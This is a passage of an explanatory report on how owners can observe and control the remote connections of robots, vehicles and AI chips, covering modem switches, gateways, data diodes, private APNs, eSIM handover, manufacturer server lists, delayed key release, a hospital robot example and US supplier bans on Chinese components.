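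A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives an answer after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. An answer from southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, but a smuggler who extracted that key could answer from a computer in Singapore.

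Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to CSET, location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not to identify a specific building.

Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be working for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That claim now looks weaker, because *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy research institute IAPS, found that checks based on signal delay seem feasible in software alone and relatively cheap.

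### What Nvidia and China object to

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, Nvidia opposed built-in controls that could disable chips remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. It noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its chips. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, Nvidia also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware that officials could unlock.

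Nvidia was also answering an accusation from China, whose Cyberspace Administration had demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there was a backdoor, and nobody appears to have published evidence of one. China's worry resembles Norway's about buses from the Chinese company Yutong, that a foreign government might order the manufacturer to use its access.

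A kill switch is much more dangerous than a location check, because an attacker who took it over could stop a hospital's scanner. Taking over a well-designed location check would only reveal roughly where a chip is. Nvidia's argument is therefore strong against kill switches but weaker against location checks. A Chinese buyer could still reasonably object to both, because it would have to trust that the function did nothing else and that no later update would extend it.

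Nvidia has since moved towards location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the requirement, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

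On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which can verify where chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is evidence that the software works for willing customers, but not that it would catch a smuggler who tried to deceive it. One supplier with customers in Malaysia told Martin it would gladly install the tool if that helped those customers get approval to buy.

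### The bill before Congress

The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. On 5 December 2026 it was not law but was close to becoming part of the annual defence bill, though congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee supported adding it and other chip measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that his support was the last approval needed.

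The bill may not require a permanent connection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count as such a mechanism. Faisal says the measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly notes that operators who know when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

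Even a ping requirement would leave the owner with more visibility and control than the modem in the office's robot does. AI chips sit in data centres and have no modem of their own, so the exchange would normally cross the operator's gateway, where the operator could log it and block it. But if the law treated a missing answer as a reason to inspect, blocking the exchange would prompt an inspection, so the government could rely on the check without needing a channel that nobody can close.

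### Matching the link to the purpose

The table gives the smallest link that would serve each purpose. The last column is a judgement about who should be able to close that link.

| Purpose | Who benefits | Smallest link that would work | Should the owner be able to close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency call after a crash | Everyone in the car | Dormant until a crash or a button press | No |
| Urgent safety fix | Users and people nearby | Occasional check for updates, over any network | Yes, if a workshop can install the fix or the machine stays out of use |
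| Recovery after theft | Owner | Occasional check for a theft report, then location or a lock | Yes, but a thief should not |
| Medical alert | Patient | Outgoing alerts and a confirmation of receipt | Only with the patient's agreement |
| Remote help for a driverless car | Passengers and other road users | Live two-way link while driving | Yes, once the car has parked |
| Keeping a device off the internal network | Owner | Any link outside that network | Yes |
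| Location check for AI chips | The government that controls exports | Signed answers to occasional queries | Yes, if silence leads to an inspection |

Only the driverless car needs a continuous two-way link, and only while it drives. Its operator can keep the power to disconnect it, as long as the car can't set off without a connection. The same approach works for safety fixes. If a robot has a fault that could injure somebody, the owner can keep it offline, as long as it stays switched off until a technician repairs it.

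Even the most limited connections have drawbacks. A one-way medical alarm can't confirm to the patient that help is coming, so it needs to receive at least a short reply. A dormant modem can't report a fault to its manufacturer. The eCall regulation addresses this by requiring the car to warn its occupants if a critical failure would prevent an emergency call.

Manufacturers save money by using one modem for every service, but a driver who wants only the emergency call may then have to keep the connection that also carries telemetry and updates. Updates are the hardest to restrict, because new software could reactivate a dormant modem or add data to a report that used to contain only a location.

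## Which designs would give owners sight and control?

An update can undo many limits on a connection, so an owner who wants lasting oversight needs to control something the manufacturer can't change remotely. This could be a switch on the modem's power supply, a separate computer inside the machine, the SIM contract or a recording of the traffic.

Engineers have proposed or built seven designs that could help, and some work best together. Nearly all need the manufacturer's cooperation, even if that only means making a robot that keeps working after its owner removes the SIM card. Owners are most likely to get that cooperation before they sign the purchase contract.

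### A switch or a removable SIM

An owner can stop a modem completely by cutting its power. Purism's Librem 5 phone has a small switch that does this, and a robot or van could have one behind a locked panel. The switch has to cut the power physically, because an update could override a software button.

Removing the SIM card, as Ruter can do on its Yutong bus, stops ordinary mobile data but leaves the module running. A module without a SIM can still search for networks and, in many countries, make an emergency call.

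Many devices have a SIM that is hard to remove. GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025) lists the SIM arrangements of 336 devices that manufacturers have declared under its consumer eSIM standard since 2017, and 282 of them (84%) have a non-removable eSIM. The figure is only a rough guide to robots, because most of the devices are modems and phones. Among the 282 devices with a non-removable eSIM, 106 also have a removable one, so an owner could take out that card and leave the built-in eSIM connected.

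Without its modem, a device usually loses remote support, tracking after a theft and any updates that can't arrive another way. It can also lose anything the manufacturer routed through the same unit, such as a Toyota's front speaker or a car's emergency calling.

The switch doesn't show the owner what the device would have sent, and it may only delay the transmission. Suppose the office's delivery robot stores its five-minute reports while it is offline, which adds up to about 40 megabytes a month. If somebody turned the modem on for a repair, the robot could upload a month of reports in about half a minute at 10 megabits per second.

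### A gateway inside the machine

Ruter wants to keep its buses connected but decide what gets through. Its firewall would sit between the bus's computers and the outside world, letting Ruter log and block traffic much as an office does on its local network.

Transport companies can already buy some of the hardware. Cisco's *Connected Mass Transit Solution Overview* describes on-board mobile routers with firewalls for vehicles that also carry passenger counters and engine diagnostics. A bus company with such a router for its own systems would still have to send the manufacturer's connection through it, which may mean rewiring the telematics unit.

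Ruter says it can also delay signals to the bus, to learn about updates before they arrive. A gateway could do this by blocking the update server until staff are ready, or by storing the update file and releasing it later. It couldn't hold an encrypted connection open for a week, because the computers at both ends would time out long before that. If the manufacturer has encrypted the file, staff may learn little more than its size and when it came, but the delay still lets them try the update on one bus first.

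The gateway is another computer that somebody has to maintain. In *Cellular connectivity + Azure Sphere*, Chen and Soelling (2020) described a similar arrangement, in which a device using Azure Sphere, Microsoft's platform for secure connected devices, reaches the mobile network through a separate router. They warned that Microsoft's protection ended at the device's own network port, so an attacker could still take over the router or knock it offline. They also recommended mobile connections because these can "sidestep technical or policy obstacles". Some of those obstacles will be the firewall rules of the organisation where the device is used.

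Ruter's approach depends on the bus having only one path between the outside world and its critical functions, where engineers can put a gateway. More integrated vehicles may have no place for one. Indstøy told the Business and Trade Committee that a modern car contains 200 to 300 computers. If one central computer handles the driver assistance, the screen and the mobile connection, the modem may be on the same circuit board as the processor, with no cable between them to interrupt.

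Integration also mixes different kinds of traffic. If updates, hazard warnings and requests for remote help all use one encrypted connection, a gateway can't delay the updates without delaying the rest. A gateway on the mobile link also doesn't protect a vehicle's other radios. Indstøy said that someone near a car could use a laptop and a $10 component to fake the unencrypted signals from its tyre sensors, and that a car may stop if it detects a flat tyre.

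A simpler alternative is to buy vehicles without remote updates, like Singapore's Yutong buses. The country's transport authority said in a statement cited by RSIS (2026) that the buses have worked as intended since 2020.

### Letting battery status out but no commands in

Indstøy told the committee that it was fine for a manufacturer to read a car's battery status but not to be able to crash the car remotely. He said that separating the two kinds of access was "very doable" but that nobody currently regulates it. He also said that today's vehicles lack layered security, so providers have direct access to their most sensitive parts.

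The strictest way to separate them is a one-way link, often called a data diode, like the one Idaho National Laboratory recommends for batteries. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. In a bus, the computer that reads the battery would connect to the light source and the modem to the sensor. The computer could then send data to the modem but receive nothing back through the link. An update couldn't change this, because the link has no hardware for sending data the other way.

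Ordinary internet connections don't work across a diode, because the sender needs the receiver to confirm each delivery. The battery computer would have to send every reading several times and assume that one copy arrives. A second computer, next to the modem, would then forward the readings over a normal connection.

This may also let the owner see what data leaves. TLS starts with a two-way exchange, so it can't run across the diode either. Unless the manufacturer encrypts the readings another way, the owner can copy and read them as they cross.

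Blocking all incoming messages also blocks the useful ones. Someone has to install updates by cable, and a bus company can't warm its buses remotely before the morning shift. A filter that lets through a short list of harmless commands, such as one that turns on the heating, would keep more functions. But a filter is software and may contain mistakes, and the manufacturer must not be able to update it through the same modem.

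How useful a diode is for an AI-powered robot depends on where the model runs. A robot that sends camera images to a remote model and acts on the reply is in effect taking commands from outside, so a diode would disable it. A robot with its model on board, or on a computer in the same building, could keep working. Even then, a diode can't stop harmful instructions already in the software, like those researchers say they found in the Polish trains.

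### Bringing mobile traffic back to the owner

With a private APN, the owner can leave the modem in place and change where its data goes. The arrangement has four steps:

1. The owner takes out a contract with a mobile operator for the APN and a SIM for each device.
2. The mobile operator restricts those SIMs to that APN.
3. When a device connects, the operator sends its data through an encrypted tunnel to the owner's gateway.
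4. The gateway logs the traffic and passes on to the internet only what the owner allows.

This would restore most of the records the office lost when its robot got a SIM card. The firewall rule could also block the robot's traffic again, though TLS would still hide the content.

The owner pays for the contract and for someone to run the tunnel. The robot's mobile link also becomes less independent, because if the office's internet connection failed, the link would fail too unless the tunnel had a second route.

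The second step is easy to overlook, but the device chooses which APN to request. If the SIM also works with a standard APN, a changed setting could send the data straight to the public internet. A second subscription on a built-in eSIM would have the same effect. Text messages, which the Tesla in the test tent accepted, also bypass the APN. An owner can ask the mobile operator to block texts to its SIMs, after checking that the device doesn't need them.

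### Taking over the eSIM

A private APN requires a subscription in the owner's name, which is difficult if the manufacturer has soldered in an eSIM. GSMA's SGP.32, the standard for eSIMs in connected machines, offers a way to replace the subscription remotely. It relies on the eIM (eSIM IoT Remote Manager), a service that decides which subscription a device uses. Onomondo's *What is an eIM?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells mobile connections for machines, describes how this works:

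1. Whoever manages the devices tells the eIM to move a robot to a new mobile operator.
2. The eIM prepares a signed instruction.
3. A small program in the robot or its eSIM chip, which contacts the eIM at regular intervals, collects the instruction.
4. The program downloads a profile, the data for the new subscription, from a server that holds the operator's profiles.
5. The eIM can then have the chip switch to the new profile.

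The chip accepts instructions only from an "associated" eIM, which GSMA defines as one whose details the chip holds and uses to verify commands. Control of the subscription therefore depends on whose eIM is on the chip's list. To hand over a robot, the manufacturer's eIM would add the owner's eIM to the list, and the owner's eIM would then delete the manufacturer's. If both stayed on the list, the manufacturer might be able to switch the robot back to its own subscription. An owner can request the list and check it using a procedure in GSMA's *SGP.32 v1.2* (2024).

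The handover may fail at the start. According to Onomondo, every chip must support changes to its list of accepted eIMs, but an eIM doesn't have to be able to make them. If the manufacturer's eIM can't add another, the owner can't make the chip accept a new one, and the robot stays tied to the original eIM for as long as it is in use.

It is unclear how many eIMs have this limitation. A figure of 63% circulated in 2026, probably from Henrik Aagaard, Onomondo's technology chief. He said in Onomondo's *eSIM IoT isn't connectivity* (2026) that GSMA statistics showed "five out of eight" vendors (62.5%) locking their customers in. He repeated the point in Developing Telecoms' *Could eSIM IoT lock emerging markets out of global cellular connectivity?*, writing that a recent GSMA report showed that most eIMs are non-configurable.

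GSMA's compliance report for 2025 doesn't support this. It lists five eIM products, two of which (40%) can't change the chip's list. In the report, eight is the number of eSIM chips declared under the new standard. Aagaard may have used a later count or combined the two numbers by mistake. Onomondo is also entering this market and advertises the freedom to leave, so it benefits if buyers worry about being locked in.

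Neither percentage means much with so few products. A sixth eIM would change the 40% to either 33% or 50%. The count also gives every product equal weight, although one may manage a thousand devices and another a million.

A buyer can instead check the form that a particular eIM's vendor submits to GSMA, which lists the product's optional features. The form from Kigen (2025), a British eSIM company, lists "eIM Configuration Operations", the feature an owner needs for a handover. A robot manufacturer should be able to supply this kind of form for the eIM it uses.

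The public tests so far have covered an easier task, changing the mobile provider. An owner who takes over from a manufacturer also has to change the eIM. In April 2026 the industry group IoT Stars moved live devices between three connectivity providers. According to Kigen, the test used five SIMs in five host devices, all connected to Kigen's own eIM. The hosts were development boards for engineers rather than finished machines, and GSMA's report lists no finished device under the new standard.

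Products from different vendors can fail to work together even when each one complies with the standard. *The hidden complexity of IoT eSIM rollouts* (Lemberg, 2026) describes chips that contacted an eIM but failed every attempt to change a profile, because the two vendors handled security certificates differently. Lemberg is product chief at a company that sells such services. *Discussions at IoT Tech Expo Global highlighted shifts in IoT network standards* (Saunders, 2026), written after a London trade show, similarly concludes that SGP.32 won't fully solve compatibility problems.

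Lemberg also warns about the bootstrap profile, the factory-installed subscription that a chip uses for its first connection. Some vendors prevent customers from deleting it. Lemberg objects mainly to the continuing cost, but the profile may also connect the device under the manufacturer's contract. Seven of the eight chips in GSMA's report can fall back to a chosen profile when a connection fails. If the owner blocked the robot's reports at its gateway, the robot might treat this as a failed connection and switch to the bootstrap profile. The owner should make sure that its own subscription is the fallback, or turn the function off.

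An owner who controls the eIM can disable the subscription and choose who provides the next one. The owner should then be able to get usage totals from the mobile operator. To see which servers the device contacts, the owner would also need a private APN.

### A list of permitted destinations

To limit a robot to the servers it needs, a firewall must have a list of them. RFC 8520, an internet standard from 2019, has the manufacturer write this list, called a Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD).

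When a MUD-capable device joins a network, it announces a web address where the manufacturer keeps the list. Software on the owner's network downloads the list, checks the manufacturer's signature and turns the entries into firewall rules. For the office's robot, the list might contain the report server, the update server and the lift controller. If the manufacturer had also listed the server that received the unexplained 40-megabyte upload, the firewall would have let the upload through.

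MUD requires little of the owner and mainly helps to constrain a device. It also makes the logs easier to read, because any connection refused under MUD is one the manufacturer didn't declare. The owner can also block servers that the manufacturer permits.

The manufacturer can also add to the list. The standard lets it set how often the owner's network should check for a new version, from once an hour to once a week. If the owner accepts new versions automatically, the robot could gain a destination that no one in the office has approved. It would be safer for the software to report each change and wait for approval.

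MUD works best for simple machines. The standard excludes general-purpose computers because their manufacturers can't predict what they will connect to. The manufacturer of a robot that orders food from whichever restaurant its user names has the same problem. It would have to list so many destinations that the list would offer little protection, or send all requests through its own server, which would hide the final destination from the owner.

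The rules also apply only where the owner has a gateway. A manufacturer could publish an accurate list for the robot's Wi-Fi connection and leave its mobile connection unrestricted. An owner with a private APN or a gateway inside the machine could apply the same list to the mobile traffic, but might have to load it by hand.

### Reading the traffic afterwards

None of these designs reliably lets an owner read what a device sends. Handing over the encryption keys while they are in use would be dangerous, because whoever had them could also forge messages. Wilson, Wahby and colleagues at Stanford proposed a way around this in *Trust but Verify* (2017). The device releases its keys only after it has stopped using them:

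1. A recorder on the owner's network stores the device's encrypted traffic.
2. The owner requests an audit through the manufacturer's website.
3. The device and the server switch to new keys, and the server confirms that it no longer accepts the old ones.
4. The device gives the owner the old keys, with a signed fingerprint of everything it sent and received while they were in use.
5. The recorder uses the keys to decrypt the stored traffic and checks it against the fingerprint.

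The confirmation in the third step prevents forgery. Without it, somebody who obtained the old keys might still be able to order a smart lock to open. The signed fingerprint similarly prevents anyone with the old keys from adding false messages to the recording. A dishonest device might also supply a false key that decrypts the recording into something harmless. To prevent this, the recorder checks that every decrypted message has a valid TLS structure, which is practically impossible with a false key.

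The device receives no sign of the audit until it has already sent the traffic, so a manufacturer can't program it to send less during an inspection. For the same reason, a consumer group could buy a few robots in a shop and audit them on behalf of everyone who owns that model.

The researchers built a temperature sensor to measure the overhead. Sending data took about 22% more processor time because the device had to calculate the fingerprint while sending. The extra time amounts to about two seconds per gigabyte, or less than a tenth of a second for the robot's 40-megabyte upload. Each audit added roughly 1.5 kilobytes of traffic, a third of the size of one status report.

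The design lets the owner see the traffic but not control it, because each message arrives long before the owner can read it. A manufacturer could also encrypt sensitive data a second time inside the TLS connection, so the released keys would reveal only more encrypted data. The recorder can store only the traffic that passes through it, and Wilson and colleagues say their method can't detect a hidden wireless modem. If the modem is known, a private APN could route its traffic through the recorder.

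Since 2017, the technology has become easier to use, but no manufacturer appears to have put the full scheme into a product. TLS 1.3, completed in 2018, includes a quick way to change keys, which the researchers expected almost every updated server to support. Devices were slower to adopt TLS 1.3, and APNIC's *How effective is HTTPS/TLS usage in the consumer IoT ecosystem?* (2022) reported that most consumer devices still relied on TLS 1.2. The guidance for using TLS 1.3 in small devices, *TLS/DTLS 1.3 Profiles for the Internet of Things* (Tschofenig, Fossati and Richardson, 2025), was still a draft in October 2025.

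The main obstacle is probably commercial, because the scheme also works with TLS 1.2 and needs no new software on most servers. Wilson and colleagues wrote that the many companies they had approached responded positively. The companies' most common worry was that owners would misunderstand raw data, such as by panicking over a carbon monoxide reading of 2 parts per million when the recommended limit is 9. But even companies that like the idea may have little reason to build it if no customer or law requires it.

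### How the designs compare

The table assumes that each design works as intended.

| Design | Can the owner observe? | Can the owner constrain? | Main cost | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch or removable SIM | No | Yes, but all or nothing | Remote support and updates | A second, built-in eSIM stays active |
| Gateway inside the machine | Yes, except encrypted content | Yes, including delays | Another computer to fit and maintain | Some connections don't pass through it |
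| Telemetry out, no commands in | Possibly, where data crosses the one-way link | Commands yes, reports no | Updates by cable | Harmful code is already on board |
| Private APN | Yes, except encrypted content | Yes | A mobile contract and a tunnel | The device uses another APN or subscription |
| Control of the eSIM | Usage totals only | Yes, by disabling or replacing the subscription | An eIM service | The manufacturer's eIM can't add another |
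| Manufacturer's list (MUD) | Undeclared connections stand out | Yes, at a gateway | Little, if the manufacturer publishes a list | The manufacturer lengthens the list |
| Delayed release of keys | Yes, including content, but only afterwards | No | Changes to the device's software | Data has a second layer of encryption |

### Ten robots for a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to buy ten robots to carry medicines, meals and laboratory samples between wards. The hospital will both own and operate them. Each robot uses the hospital's Wi-Fi to receive jobs and call lifts. It also has a built-in eSIM on the manufacturer's contract, for status reports, updates and help from a remote operator when it gets stuck. The robots have cameras and will pass patients all day.

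The robots may not need the mobile link. They never leave the building, and the hospital's Wi-Fi covers the wards, so all three services could use the Wi-Fi, where the hospital already has a gateway. The best choice is probably to order the robots with the modem's power disconnected and put them in their own network segment. That costs much less than any way of monitoring a mobile connection.

The manufacturer then supplies a list of the servers the robots need, as a MUD file or a page in the contract, and the firewall blocks everything else. The manufacturer should also supply an unencrypted sample of each type of report. The real reports are encrypted, but the hospital can compare their sizes with the sample's. If the sample is 4.5 kilobytes and the robots send 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes, those reports have little room for pictures of patients.

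Remote help needs more care, because the operator can see through the robot's cameras and move it. The hospital can keep remote access off until a robot gets stuck and a staff member turns it on. If each robot needs help twice a day for five minutes, access is on for 100 of 14,400 robot-minutes a day, or about 0.7% of the time. A porter can also push a stuck robot aside, which may often be quicker.

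To test an update, the hospital blocks the update server for nine of its ten robots and lets the tenth install the new version. Staff watch that robot for two weeks, especially around beds and wheelchairs. If the update is faulty, the hospital loses one robot instead of all ten. If the update fixes a dangerous fault, two weeks is too long to wait, and the other nine should stay parked until they have it.

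The manufacturer might object that the Wi-Fi doesn't reach the basement tunnel to the laboratory. The hospital could extend the Wi-Fi or, if that is impractical, use a private APN with its own SIMs. If a mobile operator charged £150 a month for the APN and £5 for each SIM, it would cost £12,000 over five years. These prices are invented, but the hospital can do the same sum with a real quotation.

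The private APN would also let the hospital set a simple alarm. Ten robots that each send 1.3 megabytes of reports a day use 13 megabytes in total. If the hospital sets an alert at 100 megabytes a day and sends updates over Wi-Fi, normal reports won't trigger it. A single robot streaming video at 4 megabits per second would trigger it in about three minutes.

To use its own SIMs, the hospital needs either robots with a card slot or control of the built-in eSIM. A slot is simpler for ten robots in one building, provided the built-in eSIM is off. If the manufacturer offers only the eSIM, the hospital should ask for the eIM's compliance form and make the handover of control a condition of the purchase. It could try the system cheaply first. Cooke (2026), in *Kigen Shows That SGP.32 Is Ready and Raring to Go*, describes a starter kit with ten eSIMs and three months' access to an eIM. Those eSIMs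 are separate from the ones built into the robots, so a successful trial wouldn't show that control of the built-in ones can be transferred.

The other designs suit this hospital less well. Putting a gateway inside each robot would require modifying all ten, could lead to a warranty dispute over each one, and would add little to what the existing gateway provides. A data diode would block remote help and updates. Delayed release of keys would be valuable in a building full of patients, but the manufacturer is unlikely to develop it for an order of ten robots. A group of hospitals that bought several hundred together would have a better chance of getting it.

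Before it pays the final instalment, the hospital should test one robot for a month with its modem off and every outside connection blocked. A shorter test could mislead, because Narayanan's vacuum cleaner worked for a few days without sending its reports before it stopped. If the robot is still delivering samples at the end of the month, the hospital can be fairly confident that it can disconnect the fleet in an emergency. If the robot has stopped, the manufacturer has to explain the failure while the hospital can still refuse the other nine.

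## Do supplier bans and product certificates protect the owner's oversight?

The hospital could insist on a month's trial because the manufacturer wanted its final payment. Someone who buys a single robot or car lacks that leverage and depends on what the law requires of every seller. Some laws keep equipment off the market because of who made it or where, while others set security requirements for equipment from any country.

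Legislators wrote most of these rules to stop foreign spying, sabotage or criminal hacking, so it would be unfair to call them failures for not protecting the owner's oversight. But an owner needs to know whether a law requires the seller to disclose every radio, list the servers the machine contacts, provide a way to disconnect the machine and keep using it, or hand over records of its traffic.

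### The Covered List

Most electronic products need an authorisation from the FCC before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't get one. The FCC maintains the list but can add equipment only after a national security authority determines that it poses an unacceptable risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the newer restrictions name no country, though people widely understand them to target China.

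Until December 2025, the entries on the FCC's list named companies, such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Since then, the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products. The full list published on 20 August (FCC, 2026) includes drones (added in December 2025), routers (March 2026), and "advanced robotic devices" and power inverters (both 28 July 2026). A manufacturer can apply for an exemption called a Conditional Approval. Only the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, can grant one for robots.

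In August, the FCC narrowed the inverter entry to inverters that can feed the public grid and that contain, or can accept, a part for wired or wireless remote communication. The Department of War reasoned that an inverter with no link to the grid poses only local risks, which people can manage locally. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, but a local shutdown is the risk that matters to the owner of an off-grid clinic.

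Under the revised entry, origin can also outweigh connectivity. The entry exempts American-made inverters if domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all parts, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. For example, an inverter assembled in Ohio from $1,000 of parts, including $700 of American parts and a $20 Chinese cellular module, would be exempt until the end of 2028. The module makes up only 2% of the parts cost, so it has little effect on whether the inverter qualifies.

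According to Morrison Foerster, products that already had an authorisation can stay on sale, but new models need their own. The FCC has also waived its rules so that robots and inverters authorised before the July listing can still receive software updates that protect consumers. The waiver is sensible because a ban on updates would leave known security holes open, but it also lets the manufacturer keep its remote link to every machine already in use.

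To get a Conditional Approval, a manufacturer must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. A robot maker could meet that condition and still hold the SIM contract, encrypt every report the robot sends and give the owner no way to disconnect it.

The router entry relates more directly to owner oversight because a router is often the owner's gateway, and a compromised one could undermine both logging and blocking. Keeping risky routers off the market may protect the owner's view of devices on the Wi-Fi, but it doesn't help with devices that have their own modems.

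### The component rule

Before October 2026, a company that wasn't on the FCC's Covered List could generally buy a chip from a listed company, build it into a product and get the product authorised. In July the FCC adopted *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), which ends this for "logic-bearing" hardware. The FCC will refuse a device that contains such a part from a listed company if it would have refused the same device from that company.

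In *美国首次动用新规，搭载海思芯片的设备被拦截*, the Chinese journalist 赖家琪 (2026) lists processors, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cellular modules among the parts affected by the new US rule. Casings, resistors and cables are exempt because they can't process anything.

The rule took effect on 13 October, and nine days later the FCC announced that it had refused its first two devices, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both use chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reports that HiSilicon markets its products as "designed for the surveillance market" and advertises built-in face detection. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the devices potential spyware, but nobody reported that either one had sent footage to anyone without permission.

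HiSilicon has no entry of its own on the Covered List, but the ban applies to it because each company's entry also covers its subsidiaries and affiliates. The rule is hard to follow because, as *Covered List Roundup* points out, there is no central list of every company whose parts trigger it.

Applicants must confirm that their products contain no prohibited parts. The FCC hasn't explained how it found the HiSilicon chips. According to 赖, the applicants may have disclosed them, or someone may have recognised them in the application photographs. If the rule depends mainly on what applicants admit, it will work best against honest companies that didn't know what their suppliers had used.

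Three further FCC proposals could help owners more than the bans do. One would require manufacturers to submit a hardware parts list, which should name any cellular module. Another would make them register products that currently need only the supplier's own declaration. American approval records are a poor guide to undeclared radios because these products are not registered now. A third would put a time limit on authorisations, so someone would have to review a product again years after its first approval.

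The US semiconductor industry's trade association objects that full parts lists could expose trade secrets and would burden companies with complex supply chains. It would rather have companies certify that they manage supply risks properly. An owner would learn nothing from such a certificate, and would benefit from a parts list only if the FCC published it or the seller had to provide a copy.

### Cars and military purchases

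The US Commerce Department completed a separate rule for cars in January 2025. It bars connectivity hardware, and software for connectivity and automated driving, from suppliers with close enough ties to China or Russia. The ban starts with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for most hardware. Charles Parton, the former diplomat, told the Business and Trade Committee that the deadlines were the end of 2026 for Chinese software and the end of 2029 for Chinese hardware. His dates roughly match the rule's, because carmakers usually start selling a model year's cars in the preceding calendar year.

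Both Teslas in the radio-proof tent had Quectel modules. The 2025 rule means Tesla will need a different supplier by model year 2030 for cars it sells in the United States, but the new module could send the same encrypted reports to the same Tesla servers. The rule also covers only passenger vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it would not apply to a city bus like Ruter's Yutong.

The Pentagon restricts its own purchases through the Section 1260H list, which names what it considers Chinese military companies. It added Quectel in January 2025, and in June 2026 it added the carmakers BYD and NIO and Unitree, which makes the G1 humanoid. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) names the ten companies removed at the same time, and Quectel is not among them. Quectel rejects its listing, says its technology is "purely civilian"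 and has sued.

Since 30 June 2026, the department has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, the ban extends to goods that include a listed company's products. This matters more for modules because buyers rarely purchase them separately. Kobes and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the regulations will cover parts within parts. A Quectel module inside a router inside an army vehicle could be one such part.

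This ban limits what one government department can buy. A private hospital can still order a robot with a Quectel module.

### Quectel, Fibocom and the rest of the market

Neither Quectel nor Fibocom, the second-largest module maker, appears on the Covered List of 20 August 2026, and the Wiley alert of 27 October mentions no restriction on modules as a category. In 2023, congressional leaders asked the FCC to consider adding both companies, and the FCC passed the request to the security agencies. By July 2026, none of those agencies had issued the determination needed to add them, according to *The Module Wars* (2026), a briefing from WireScreen, which sells supply-chain data.

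The component rule doesn't cover their modules either, because it applies only to parts from companies identified on the Covered List. So a dashboard camera with a HiSilicon chip can be refused, while an American-made robot with a Quectel modem could be approved, even though the modem connects a device to a mobile network and the chip can't do that on its own.

WireScreen puts Quectel's share of worldwide module shipments at 40 to 45% and Fibocom's at about 10%. All companies based in China had about 71% in the third quarter of 2025. *The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (Montgomery and Burnham, 2026), a paper for the Washington-based policy institute Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts Quectel and Fibocom's combined share lower, at nearly 45%. An MP at the British hearing quoted 66.8% for all Chinese companies in 2022. These figures come from different trackers and years,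 but all show that Chinese companies dominate the market.

Replacing Chinese modules worldwide would be slow. Quectel shipped more than 100 million modules in 2024. If that was 40 to 45% of the market, the total was at least 220 to 250 million. The two largest American suppliers, Telit Cinterion and Semtech, had about 10% between them, which would be around 25 million modules. They would have to grow fivefold to supply Quectel's customers as well. Supplying only the United States would require less growth. Price is another obstacle, because Chinese modules typically cost 30 to 50% less. The Swiss company u-blox left the business in 2025, citing pressure from Chinese rivals.

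### The case for bans

Parton told the Business and Trade Committee that dependency is the worst danger, followed by sabotage and then data. If China had a monopoly on modules, it could threaten to withhold supplies during a dispute over Taiwan or steel. Parton also stressed that a Jaguar Land Rover with a Chinese module has the same weakness as a Chinese car. Transparency for owners would not reduce the danger of dependency, because a dominant supplier and a government willing to exploit it are enough to create that danger, even without hidden functions or secret commands.

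Montgomery and Burnham concentrate on sabotage and surveillance. Module makers can update their firmware remotely, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Montgomery and Burnham conclude that Beijing could track American troop movements or shut down ports in a crisis. They recommend that the Pentagon stop buying any Chinese modules, including those from unlisted companies, and that the FCC put Chinese module makers on the Covered List.

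They acknowledge that the risks are "so far, hypothetical", but their conclusion calls the modules "a clear and present national security risk". Their main example of remote immobilisation is the farm equipment stolen from Melitopol. At most, that case shows that John Deere can disable its own products, not that a module maker could. A government may reasonably act before anyone has been harmed, because it could not replace millions of modules in the middle of a crisis. That argument is about the consequences of being wrong and is not evidence of sabotage.

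### An approved modem is just as hard to see

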